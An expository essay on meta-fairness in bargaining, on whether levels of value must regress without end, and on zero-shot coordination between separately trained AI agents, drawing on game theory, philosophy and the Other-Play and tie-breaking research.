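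*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a mathematical version of the idea. Each player has a set of outcomes in which they don't consider themselves exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimal outcome from those in everyone's set. Sometimes several outcomes qualify. In one example, the first player in a Prisoner's Dilemma objects only if the other gets more, while the second considers any outcome fair as long as they cooperate. Both players then accept every outcome in which the second cooperates. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the procedure chooses one arbitrarily.

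### A value or a way of deciding?

If Ann accepted Ben's split, she would get $40 and he would get $60. In Dacyn's arrangement, they each average $40. Ann prefers this arrangement, although it costs Ben $20 on average and gains her nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula could account for this as envy. Dacyn explains it by a second notion of fairness, "meta-fairness" or "inexploitability". Ann uses her first notion to decide how to divide the money, and the second to decide how to treat someone whose first notion is different. The second is a higher-order value above fairness, which was itself a higher-order value above wanting money.

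Dacyn accepts that valuing fairness because you want everyone to get something differs from valuing it for tactical reasons. But Dacyn doubts that an agent's decision-making can be separated in a principled way into a "utility function" (what it wants) and a "decision theory" (how it chooses, given what it wants). Even if it can, Dacyn sees no reason to think that meta-fairness is much simpler than ordinary fairness, or that it amounts to maximizing anything.

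Ben's refusals show why the separation is difficult. Once Ann has demanded $60, he gets $40 by accepting and nothing by refusing. He might refuse because he dislikes rewarding greed, which is a matter of his utility function. Or he might care only about money and follow a decision theory that recommends refusing. Yudkowsky appeals to logical decision theory, a family that includes the functional decision theory mentioned earlier. A responder who follows such a theory takes into account that the proposer may have predicted the response before making the offer. If Ben refuses such demands a third of the time, we can't tell from his behaviour alone which explanation is right.

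Other cases could reveal whether Ben refuses only as a tactic or also because he dislikes rewarding greed. Suppose Ann knew nothing about how Ben, or anyone like him, responds to demands. His policy could not have influenced hers, so the tactical reason to refuse would disappear, but any dislike of rewarding greed would remain. This suggests that the tactic and the dislike can be separated, at least in favourable conditions. In ordinary life the test may be hard to apply, because people usually know something about each other, and a tactic that someone has used for years can become something they care about.

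Dacyn also points out that it is hard to define resistance to exploitation using utility alone. To check that Ben doesn't gain from being biased, we compare what he gets if he thinks he deserves $60 with what he gets if he thinks he deserves $80. He has a different utility function in each case, and the scale of each function is arbitrary, so we can compare the dollars he gets but not the utilities. Dacyn concludes that the rule needs at least the concept of a "resource".

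When there is no money to count, people need another way to measure how well each of them does. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, imagine two Roman consuls choosing a policy between 0 and 1. Caesar prefers lower numbers and Bibulus prefers higher ones. If policy *x* gives Caesar a utility of 1 − *x* and Bibulus a utility of √*x*, the policy that maximizes the lower of the two utilities is about 0.38. But a utility of *x* would rank the policies for Bibulus exactly as √*x* does, and using it would move the answer to 0.5. Echenique and Núñez avoid this by measuring a policy's value to a consul as the fraction of all policies that he likes no more than that one. This gives 0.5 whichever utility functions we use to represent the consuls' rankings. But the fraction depends on how we measure sets of policies, and a measure that gave more weight to low numbers would produce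 a different compromise.

A commenter on Dacyn's follow-up thought the post amounted to accepting ordinary game theory, which treats games with several players separately from single-player maximization. Dacyn replied "Fair enough" and admitted to perhaps not knowing that framework well enough to judge. The commenter was right that game theorists can study all these rules as strategies. But the partners' bargaining game has many equilibria, so game theorists would still need a reason to expect one rule rather than another. Economists have looked for such a reason by treating the choice of rule as a game too.

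### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

Nash's rule is a bargaining solution, a rule that uses the players' utilities to select one agreement for every bargaining problem. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) treat different solutions as different notions of fairness and equity. Two people who favour different solutions are therefore in much the same position as Ann and Ben.

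Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 lottery tickets, as in Roth and Malouf's experiment. Their tickets are for separate prizes, so each player's number of tickets measures their utility. Ann can get all the tickets, but the rules limit Ben to 60. If they don't agree, neither gets any.

If Ann gets *x* tickets and Ben gets 100 − *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*). This is highest at 50 each, so Nash's solution is an equal division. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have got, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ann's maximum is 100 and Ben's is 60, so if tickets can be split, she gets 62.5 and he gets 37.5, each 62.5 percent of their own maximum. Ann might argue that Ben should expect less because he could never have got as much. Ben might reply that the limit of 60 doesn't matter, since nobody is proposing to give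 him more than that.

van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, designed a procedure for such disagreements. Each player names a solution and demands what it gives them. The procedure then removes every agreement that gives a player more than they demanded. The players apply their solutions to what remains, make new demands, and continue in this way. If Ann names Kalai–Smorodinsky and Ben names Nash, the first four rounds are as follows.

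| Round | Most Ann could get | Most Ben could get | Ann demands | Ben demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 50 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 50 | 52.6 | 50 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 50 | 51.3 | 50 |

Ann's demand approaches 50 because her solution depends on the most she could get, and each round lowers that amount. Ben's demand stays at 50 because Nash's solution satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing agreements it didn't select doesn't change the one it selects. They therefore end up with Nash's solution.

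Choosing a solution is now a game in its own right. The table shows how many tickets each player ends up with, Ann's first.

| | Ben: Nash | Ben: Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Nash** | 50, 50 | 50, 37.5 |
| **Ann: Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 50, 50 | 62.5, 37.5 |

The players are in equilibrium when both name Nash's solution, but not when both name Kalai–Smorodinsky, because Ben could then switch and get 50 instead of 37.5. Van Damme proved a general result of this kind for solutions that satisfy four conditions: they select Pareto optimal agreements, don't depend on the scale of the utilities, treat the players symmetrically, and never make a player worse off when the opponent becomes more averse to risk. According to a review of the theorem, Nash's is the only such solution that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

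The theorem doesn't give Ann a positive reason to name Nash in this problem. If Ben names it, she gets 50 whichever solution she names, so the equilibrium isn't strict. She might as well name Kalai–Smorodinsky and hope that Ben does too, since the outcome would still be 50 each if he named Nash. In this case, the procedure determines the division but not which idea of fairness Ann should express.

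The procedure can also waste tickets. If Ann names Nash and Ben names Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 50 and 37.5 tickets, and nobody gets the other 12.5. In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the procedure doesn't always lead to a Pareto optimal agreement, and offered a modified version with the same conclusion.

### Changing the procedure changes the winner

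Several other approaches also support Nash's solution. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained it from a game for any number of players in which they can name any bargaining solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied players who take turns making offers and are either impatient or at risk of negotiations breaking down. As the impatience or risk becomes negligible, the equilibrium outcome approaches Nash's solution. Vartiainen (2007) mentions a third approach, by Border and Segal, which starts from an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions and also supports Nash's.

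But modest changes to van Damme's procedure can favour another solution. In 1988 Youngsub Chun changed it so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution had the special status that van Damme proved for Nash's. Chun's version could also waste some of what was available, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) modified it further while still favouring the same solution. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), Naeve-Steinweg found a variant of Chun's procedure in which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game. This solution gives both players equal gains in utility, so it requires a scale for comparing those gains.

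Suppose Ann's prize is $15, Ben's is $10, and we use expected dollars as the scale. The egalitarian solution gives Ann 40 tickets and Ben 60, for expected winnings of $6 each. The prizes make no difference to the other two solutions. Ben therefore gets 37.5, 50 or 60 tickets, depending on which solution the procedure selects.

In another procedure, from *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is Nash's solution if the rules allow no revisions and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they allow all revisions. Whether players may revise their claims seems to have little to do with whether Ben's limit of 60 tickets should count against him, yet it decides the matter in this game.

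Echenique and Núñez designed their procedure to produce the compromise between the two consuls. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either chooses one of them or offers a different set, at least as large, from which Caesar must choose. If Caesar offers only the policies from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus can answer with those from 0.6 to 1, and Caesar's best choice is then 0.6. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.5, Bibulus can't get more than 0.5 with a counter-offer, so he may as well take 0.5 at once. The size requirement gives Caesar a reason to offer more policies, because without it Bibulus could answer with a set containing only his favourite.

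### What a shared procedure settles

Ann and Ben may not need to agree about fairness if they have to use a particular procedure. If a court or an employer imposed van Damme's procedure, they would get 50 tickets each in the example, even if Ann still thought Kalai–Smorodinsky was fairer. Without such an authority, it is less clear why they would follow the steps. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects to some earlier step-by-step schemes, including one by Frederik Zeuthen, because they need an outside arbiter to force the players to take each step. Van Damme's procedure seems open to the same objection, since Ann has no obvious reason to let it keep removing the agreements she likes best.

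If Ann and Ben choose the procedure themselves, Ann will prefer one that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and Ben will prefer one that leads to the egalitarian solution. They can then disagree about procedures for the same reason they disagreed about tickets, which leaves open whether they need a third level.

This disagreement matters more when the solutions are further apart. In *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, Steinerberger (2026) defines a distance between bargaining solutions and finds that Nash's, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Howard Raiffa's are strongly consistent with one another. People who favour different solutions among these three may often do better to accept the other's choice than to argue about procedures. The egalitarian solution can be much further away, because it also depends on the scale used to compare utilities. If Ann's prize were $90 instead of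 $15, the egalitarian solution would give her fewer than 7 tickets, enough to match the $6 Ben could expect to win with his maximum of 60.

Ben can refuse unfair offers some of the time without an arbiter or an agreed procedure. If Ann can predict this, she gains nothing by demanding more than he thinks she deserves. But refusing can't change her mind about who did more of the work. If she keeps demanding $60 because she thinks it is fair, they will lose about a third of the money on average, and each will blame the other.

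## Whether the levels of value must go on without end

If Ann and Ben look for a way to choose a bargaining procedure, they can disagree about that as well, and so on. Someone who acts alone can face a similar series. If she is unsure what to do, she may ask how to decide, perhaps by comparing expected utilities or by following a rule of thumb. Which of these to use is another decision she has to make somehow. In daily life people stop after finitely many steps, as Lin (2014) points out, and the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

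The commenter who raised the infinite stack in 2018 said only that there might be infinitely many possible levels above any utility function. That is harmless by itself, just as shoppers can choose a tin of soup even though there are infinitely many possible ways of choosing one. The stack causes trouble only if agents always need another level because every level leaves their choice open. It prevents them from acting only if they must consult every level first.

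*Conceptual problems with utility functions* accepts that another level of value is always possible and treats this as the reason agents can act. It also seems to accept that agents need another level whenever their values so far leave several actions open. But it doesn't accept that they must consult every level, since an agent whose first three levels leave a choice open would only have to go to the fourth.

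But an endless series of levels may not include one that settles the choice, just as the endless series of whole numbers doesn't include a largest one. If each level answers the question below it by raising a new one, an agent with infinitely many values is no closer to acting than an agent with two. The reply must therefore also assume that in each choice the agent reaches a level that leaves nothing relevant open.

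### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave levels of desire a central place in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take a drug and not to take it. The addict also has a second-order desire: he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. He therefore takes a side in his own conflict. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has no such preference and goes along with whichever desire is stronger.

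Second-order desires can conflict too. An addict who paints might want to be free of his craving but also want to keep it, because he thinks it helps his work. Frankfurt saw no limit in principle to the number of orders, but thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that it is arbitrary to stop at any particular order, because a second-order desire is just another desire, and a person could be as much of a wanton about it as about the craving. Watson thought that values were not higher-order desires, since people deliberating mostly ask which action is better, not which of their desires they would like to win. If he is right, the addict's judgement that abstaining is better is on the same level as his craving, but is a different kind of attitude to the drug.

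Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing the addict to someone doing a sum. She can check her answer, then check that check, and so on without end. But stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate reflection would change their mind.

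Frankfurt's answer works well against the idea that an agent must consult every level. The person doing the sum hasn't performed the infinitely many further checks, but she has a belief about how they would come out. She may be wrong, but that doesn't start a regress. The answer fits the shopper with two equal tins less well, because she can't believe that further reflection would favour the left-hand tin. If she expects anything, she expects every further level to leave the tins equal. That expectation also gives her a good reason to stop reflecting, and then she can pick.

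The economist Amartya Sen proposed a related structure, in which people rank their own possible rankings. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) quotes his description of these "metarankings" as reflecting what an individual "would like his preference to be". For example, someone who prefers beef to lentils may wish they preferred lentils. It is always possible to add another level of this kind. Three meals can be ranked in 6 ways, ignoring ties. Those 6 rankings can be ranked in 720 ways, and the number of ways to rank those 720 has 1,747 digits. But nobody has opinions about most of these rankings, and a person can choose lunch without having any.

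An observer also can't easily tell which level a person is acting on. Sen thought that people sometimes act as if they were maximizing a welfare function other than their own, for example when they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Silva-Leander shows that if people can have both kinds of motive, a single choice fits several combinations of them. Someone who orders lentils may like them best or may be acting on a metaranking. So when people manage to choose, that is weak evidence that they used a higher level to do it.

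A model by Isaac Levi, summarized in London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), is closer to what Dacyn described. An agent who can't reconcile her values keeps only the options that are best under at least one weighting of them. If that leaves more than one, she applies second-order values to the remaining options. If those values also conflict, she repeats the procedure.

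The graduate choosing among three jobs would rule out the original law job, because the better-paid one beats it on every weighting. If length of commute is her only second-order value, she then takes the philosophy job, because it is closer than the better-paid law job, so one extra level of value is enough to settle her choice. If someone offered her the jobs two at a time, her choices would still go in a circle. London and Mohseni note that some choices made by Levi's procedure can't be represented by any utility function, and hers are an example.

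Levi's model therefore makes clear what it means for a value to lie outside the utility function. It also shows how such values can be useful without the agent consulting all of them, since she goes up a level only when the last one left several options. But the procedure doesn't ensure that she will reach a level without conflict, because that depends on what her values are.

### The cost of working out what is best

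Suppose someone offers you a small bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics, so the theory of expected utility tells you to bet as if you had already worked it out. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that working it out would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with Savage's question of whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. The danger is that weighing the cost of thinking against its benefits also takes thought, which has its own cost.

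The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress like this in 1949 against the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. That planning would need earlier planning, and so on, so he concluded that the view was absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress isn't enough to refute a theory. The assumption of common knowledge in game theory also involves an infinite series, but nobody rejects it for that reason, and it can be restated without mentioning infinity.

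Mongin suggests testing whether the series converges. A regress of decisions is harmless if, from some level on, the principle keeps recommending the same decision, and vicious if it doesn't. He shows how optimizing can fail the test with a simplified version of a model from Mongin and Walliser's *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988).

In the model, a firm decides how many workers to hire at each wage. Suppose the most profitable number is 10 at a low wage and 6 at a high one. The firm pays programmers to work out its hiring rule, and the model assumes that, other things being equal, a rule with more distinct decisions costs more. "Hire 10 if the wage is low and 6 if it is high" contains two decisions, so it costs more than "always hire 10", which contains one, even though both rules lead the firm to hire 10 people when the wage is low. When the wage is high,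 "always hire 6" leads to the same hiring as the two-decision rule and is cheaper.

A firm that takes programming costs into account should therefore use "always hire 10" at the low wage and "always hire 6" at the high wage. But this instruction also contains two decisions, and somebody has to be paid to implement it. Once the firm counts that cost, it should replace the instruction with a simpler one, and the same problem arises one level higher because no calculation includes its own cost. Mongin proves that, given the assumption about costs, either the original rule was the same at every wage or the regress fails to converge at any wage.

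The result does the firm little harm if all rules with a single decision cost the same. The firm then hires 10 people at the low wage whichever level it stops at. Only its method of reaching that number keeps changing, and by stopping early it loses at most some programming costs. Under other assumptions, the number of workers can change too. If "always hire 8" came free with the payroll software, for example, the firm might do better to use that rule and accept the slightly lower profit. Mongin also acknowledges that the model is special because the programmers earn the same wage as everyone else, so the wage affects costs at every level. Without this link, the regress would be quite different.

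It isn't obviously irrational to stop partway through a series that doesn't converge. Dacyn argued in the 2018 thread that it seems silly to call people irrational for just doing something when the supposedly rational action "is a computation that doesn't converge".

### When the list of options stops growing

Lipman reaches a more hopeful conclusion by asking a different question. Suppose an agent can take $100, or take a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. He can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. He could also test the number on a computer. If he isn't sure his computer can do this, he could buy a book about algorithms, and he may be unsure about the book too. Each new option brings new uncertainty, along with more options for resolving it.

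We can ask whether there is a complete list of options, containing every available way to resolve the agent's uncertainty about everything on the list. Let *U*(*O*) be the uncertainty that goes with a list of options *O*, and let *D* turn an uncertainty into the options the agent has for dealing with it. A complete list is then a fixed point, a list for which

*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)).

Adding level after level without end and combining the results does not, in general, cover every plan. Consider a plan that starts with a computation that could have infinitely many results, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the result is *n*, the agent next investigates an uncertainty that first appears at level *n*. The plan takes only two steps, but no finite level contains it, because it might require a computation from a higher level. Combining all the finite levels therefore leaves it out. The agent needs a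 new level above the whole infinite series, and then more levels above that one.

Lipman proves that if this continues for long enough, the list stops growing. His most important assumption is a fixed limit on how many aspects of his uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation. The limit can be infinite, but without any limit there is no complete list, because the possible computations would outgrow the description of the agent's uncertainty. The proof also assumes that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the options he already had, and that a level that adds no options adds no uncertainty. The ordinary infinite series is enough under stricter assumptions, namely that each computation has finitely many possible results, that there is a maximum number of steps, and that the limit on what one computation can reveal is finite.

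An economist uses these levels to describe everything the agent could do, including all the ways he could think harder, and then assumes that the agent takes whatever looks best to him. So in this model further levels eventually add nothing, and the agent doesn't have to work through the earlier ones in order. He may simply take the $100 because a computer test looks like too much trouble.

Lipman says that Mongin and Walliser's approach and conclusions are quite different from his. But the results are compatible. In the firm's case, the best method keeps changing as the firm counts more costs, whereas Lipman shows that the list of methods can be complete.

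A complete list can still contain a tie. The shopper's list might include reading both labels, asking an assistant, and thinking about whether to ask. If she expects none of these to be worth the trouble, taking the left-hand tin and taking the right-hand tin are still tied as her best options. Lipman's theorem shows that the description of her choice can be completed, but it doesn't pick out a single action, as Dacyn's further values were meant to do.

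### Not knowing how to deal with not knowing

People can also be uncertain about how to act under uncertainty. Andrew Sepielli discussed the resulting regress in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…* (2014). In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (2021), Philip Trammell gave conditions under which the regress converges.

Suppose a woman can choose a safe act worth 2.6 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. She can't decide between two ways of valuing the risky act. One takes the average, which is 4. The other is more cautious and gives the lower value three quarters of the weight, which makes the act worth 2. She should take the risk under the first rule but not the second.

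She thinks each rule is equally likely to be right, so she is now uncertain whether the risky act is worth 4 or 2. She could apply either rule to this uncertainty too. Averaging gives 3, while the cautious rule gives 2.5. Those answers also differ, so she can apply both rules again.

| Level | Value of the risky act by averaging | Value by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
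| 3 | 2.75 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 2.6875 | 2.65625 |

The difference between the two rules' values shrinks by three quarters with each level, and both values approach 8/3, or about 2.67. From the third level on, the risky act ranks above the safe one under both rules. She can stop there without finding out which rule is correct, because every later value lies between the two she already has.

The two rules could instead be extreme, with an optimistic rule that gives an uncertain act the highest value it might have and a pessimistic rule that gives it the lowest. The risky act is then worth 8 under the optimistic rule and 0 under the pessimistic one. If she is unsure which rule to use, the act may be worth 8 or 0, and applying the rules to this new uncertainty gives 8 and 0 again. The disagreement therefore stays the same however many levels she adds.

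Trammell's result covers any finite set of acts, provided the agent can measure how much better one act is than another, not merely rank them. It also requires other conditions, which are too weak to single out a particular decision theory. Weaker conditions are enough if the levels continue beyond the ordinary infinite series, as Lipman's do.

Even when the values converge, the agent may not have a single best act. If the safe act were worth exactly 8/3, averaging would favour the risky act at every finite level and the cautious rule would favour the safe one, but the two acts would be tied in the limit.

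### Rules for choosing rules

Groups face the regress when they choose their own procedures. Alameddine (1990), in *Some Problems of Infinite Regress in Social-Choice Models*, finds it in the philosopher David Gauthier's attempt to derive principles of justice from bargaining. Gauthier requires that everyone be equally able to advance their own interests in the bargaining. Alameddine objects that this requirement is already a principle of justice, so the parties ought to have agreed on it in an earlier round. They would have needed to agree on the rules of that round too.

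His solution is to look for a "universal mechanism", a procedure whose possible moves include every proposal to change it. A club has something like this if its members can propose changes to any rule, including the rule about changing rules. Alameddine adapts a construction by the economist Spyros Vassilakis, who treated the problem as another search for a fixed point. The construction uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them.

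The theorem behind the construction assumes three things about the category, the collection of structures and maps in which the search takes place. The category must contain a "terminal" object, to which every object has exactly one map. Every infinite chain of levels must have a limit. And the operation that adds a level must be continuous, meaning that applying it to the limit of a chain gives the same result as applying it at every level and then taking the limit. A greatest fixed point then exists and is unique apart from differences in labelling. Lipman had to go beyond the ordinary infinite series because his operation is not always continuous.

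A universal mechanism would let Ann propose van Damme's procedure for dividing the tickets and Ben propose the one that favours the egalitarian solution, but it wouldn't make either accept the other's proposal. Alameddine makes the same point more generally when he treats being a Nash equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient for an outcome to count as the solution of a game. The mechanism would let Ann and Ben argue about procedures without an outsider imposing one.

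A group could instead look for a rule that would choose itself. Suppose seven people vote on three options.

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | a | b | c |
| **2** | b | c | a |
| **2** | c | b | a |

Plurality voting selects the option with the most first places, which is *a* with three. The Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so it selects *b*, which gets nine points while the others get six each. If the group votes on which of these rules to use, the four of the seven people who prefer *b* to *a* will vote for the Borda rule. A group that used plurality voting to choose its voting rule would therefore replace it with the Borda rule.

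Semih Koray proved in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000) that, under certain conditions, only dictatorial rules select themselves against any finite set of rival rules, whatever people's preferences. The result covers rules that select exactly one option, treat the options alike whatever their names, and select an option that everyone ranks first. It assumes that people rank all the options without ties and judge a rule only by the option it would select. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator, say Ann, always gets her favourite option under it, so no rival rule can offer her anything better.

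Even so, some groups can escape the regress without a dictator. Koray's condition has to hold for all possible preferences and all possible rival rules, whereas an actual group has particular preferences and usually considers only a few rules. The seven voters are choosing between just two, the Borda rule and plurality voting. With only two options, both rules select whichever one most people prefer, so both select the Borda rule here. The result is the same whichever of them the group uses at this level or any higher one, so the voters can stop almost at once. Koray and Arkadii Slinko later found that some rules other than dictatorship also choose themselves if a constitution excludes inefficient rivals.

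### Racing to decide first

In a game, going up a level can give one player an advantage over another. Suppose Ann and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight, and each wants the other to swerve.

| | Ben: swerve | Ben: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann: straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two strict equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If Ben will look at Ann's plan and choose his best response to it, she should commit to going straight. Ben then swerves, because that gives him 1 instead of 0, and Ann gets 3. Ann gains by thinking about how Ben chooses instead of what he will do.

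Abram Demski discussed this kind of reasoning in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. UDT (updateless decision theory) is a proposal from alignment research in which an agent chooses a whole policy for responding to information before taking any of it into account. This works well against someone who simply responds, but two such agents, in Demski's words, "race to decide how to decide first".

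A second table shows why neither driver can count on winning. Suppose each can either commit to going straight or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, both swerve to be safe.

| | Ben: wait | Ben: commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: wait** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann: commit** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same as before. Ann could try to move up another level by settling her policy before Ben decides whether to commit. If he can do the same, they face the same game again, except that the actions take longer to describe.

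The extra levels also make the decision harder. A driver has two actions, four ways of responding to the other driver's action, 16 ways of responding to the other's way of responding, and 65,536 at the next level. Yet a driver who wants to commit first has less time to compare the options. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

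Demski thought that players generally need to learn which equilibrium they are in, from experience or from imagining the game many times, although repetition creates further equilibria. Someone replied that no strategy can be best against everyone. If some drivers always go straight and others always swerve, the right action depends on which kind is coming. Ann might still win because her car radio works and she can announce her commitment first, which would settle the game without changing either driver's values.

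### What another level can add

In the meeting game, the station and the museum are interchangeable in their payoffs. If Ann and Ben add a level of value to choose between them, and build it from the payoffs by a method that treats the two places alike, the places are interchangeable on that level too. The same is true of a third level built this way from the first two, of every level after it, and even of a level above the whole infinite series. Ann and Ben therefore can't use levels built this way to choose the station over the museum, however many they add.

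A single level is enough if it contains something that distinguishes the places, such as a shared habit of meeting where the trains are. Dacyn could reply that a "continual supply of values" means a supply of new content, not more levels of the same kind. That would avoid the problem, but the new content would then settle the choice, whatever its level. The existence of a higher level also gives no reason to expect new content there. An agent might have such content in one case and not in another.

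The 2018 commenter was therefore right that another level is always possible, at least if nothing limits what the levels can contain, but this alone doesn't stop anyone from acting. An agent doesn't have to consult all the levels when it can tell that they would agree, as in the example with averaging and caution. When it can tell that they would keep disagreeing, as with optimism and pessimism, it also has no reason to consult them, because further thought would take time without producing an answer.

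An agent also doesn't always need another level of values, since it can sometimes just pick an action, as the walker at the fork could have done. Picking works less well when two people have to make matching choices, but a further value helps them only if each expects the other to use it too.

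## Artificial agents whose objective leaves several policies equally good

One plan for aligning an AI system is to learn what people value, express it as a utility function, and give that function to a general-purpose maximizer. Dacyn's 2018 post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* concludes that this plan fails because there is no "pure essence of rational agenthood" to attach the values to. A function that only ranks states of the world would leave out the part of people's values that shapes how they decide. Dacyn thought this called for radically different approaches to alignment, but didn't yet know what they were.

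Part of this claim can be tested, because engineers often give a system an objective that several policies satisfy equally well. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system might meet. Training moves the system towards one of the best policies, so it doesn't freeze like the donkey. Which policy it learns may depend only on the random numbers that the training started from. This is usually harmless if the system works alone, but it matters more when the system has to work with another one that learned a different policy.

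### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

Developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which one learning program controls both players and improves them together. Each pair settles on one of the nine better levers and gets 1 every time. One pair might settle on the fourth lever and another on the seventh. If an agent from the first pair then plays with an agent from the second, they get nothing. Across many such pairings, the chance of a match is one in nine, so the average score is about 0.11.

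Ann and Ben had the same problem with the two cafés and the park. Only arbitrary labels distinguish the nine levers, so agents trained separately should pull the remaining lever, which pays 0.9. Self-play never arrives at that policy, because two players who learn together can settle on one of the nine and earn more.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the partner that an agent practises with. In each practice game the program relabels the levers at random for each player, using only relabellings that leave the payoffs as they were. Training then looks for the policy

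π\* = arg max E<sub>φ</sub>[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where *J* is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling. An agent that always pulls its fourth lever now has a partner whose "fourth" could be any of the nine, so it averages 1/9. The lever that pays 0.9 has no twin to swap places with. An agent that pulls it finds its partner there every time and gets 0.9.

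Neither agent has acquired a new value, since both still maximize the same reward. The difference is that they practiced on the assumption that a stranger won't share their labels.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints about colour and rank. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play used those swaps as its relabellings. The researchers trained twelve agents by each of four methods, two of which added the task of predicting whether a card was playable.

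| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with the extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Extra task and Other-Play** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Plain self-play produced private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-Play removes codes that depend on a particular colour. It can't, however, remove a code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because swapping the colours leaves that code unchanged.

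Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices), so coordinating well with similar agents did not ensure that it would coordinate well with people.

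### A tie one level up

In the lever game, Other-Play leaves a single best policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that it can leave several in other games. Their main example has two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did.

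In the first round the agents can only pull a lever at random. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they pull at random again. Two separately trained agents have the following expected total payoffs.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats after a match** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
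| **Agent switches after a match** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first round is worth 0 on average. Half the time the agents match, and the second round is then worth 1 if they follow the same rule and −1 if they don't. Both rules are optimal under Other-Play, and training produced both in the experiments. If each rule is equally likely, the agents average 0, the same as if they pulled at random throughout. They face the same problem as in the meeting game, but must coordinate on a rule instead of on the station or the museum.

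Treutlein and colleagues solved the problem with a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies by Other-Play (up to 32 in the experiments), scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A neural network with random, untrained weights computes each score from a record of play. If all the developers use the same network, they tend to keep compatible policies. The researchers proved that an idealized version of this method does as well as any method can when developers share an algorithm but no labels.

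The tie-breaking rule is the kind of extra level that Dacyn's reply called for, and it settles the choice. But its scores are random numbers, and it works only because every developer uses the same ones. Developers who can agree on a random network could just as well agree to repeat after a match. Treutlein and colleagues were dissatisfied with their solution for a similar reason, since this research was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements. They would accept tie-breaks based on plausible "meta conventions", such as repeating whatever has worked, and a shared preference for simplicity might support such conventions.

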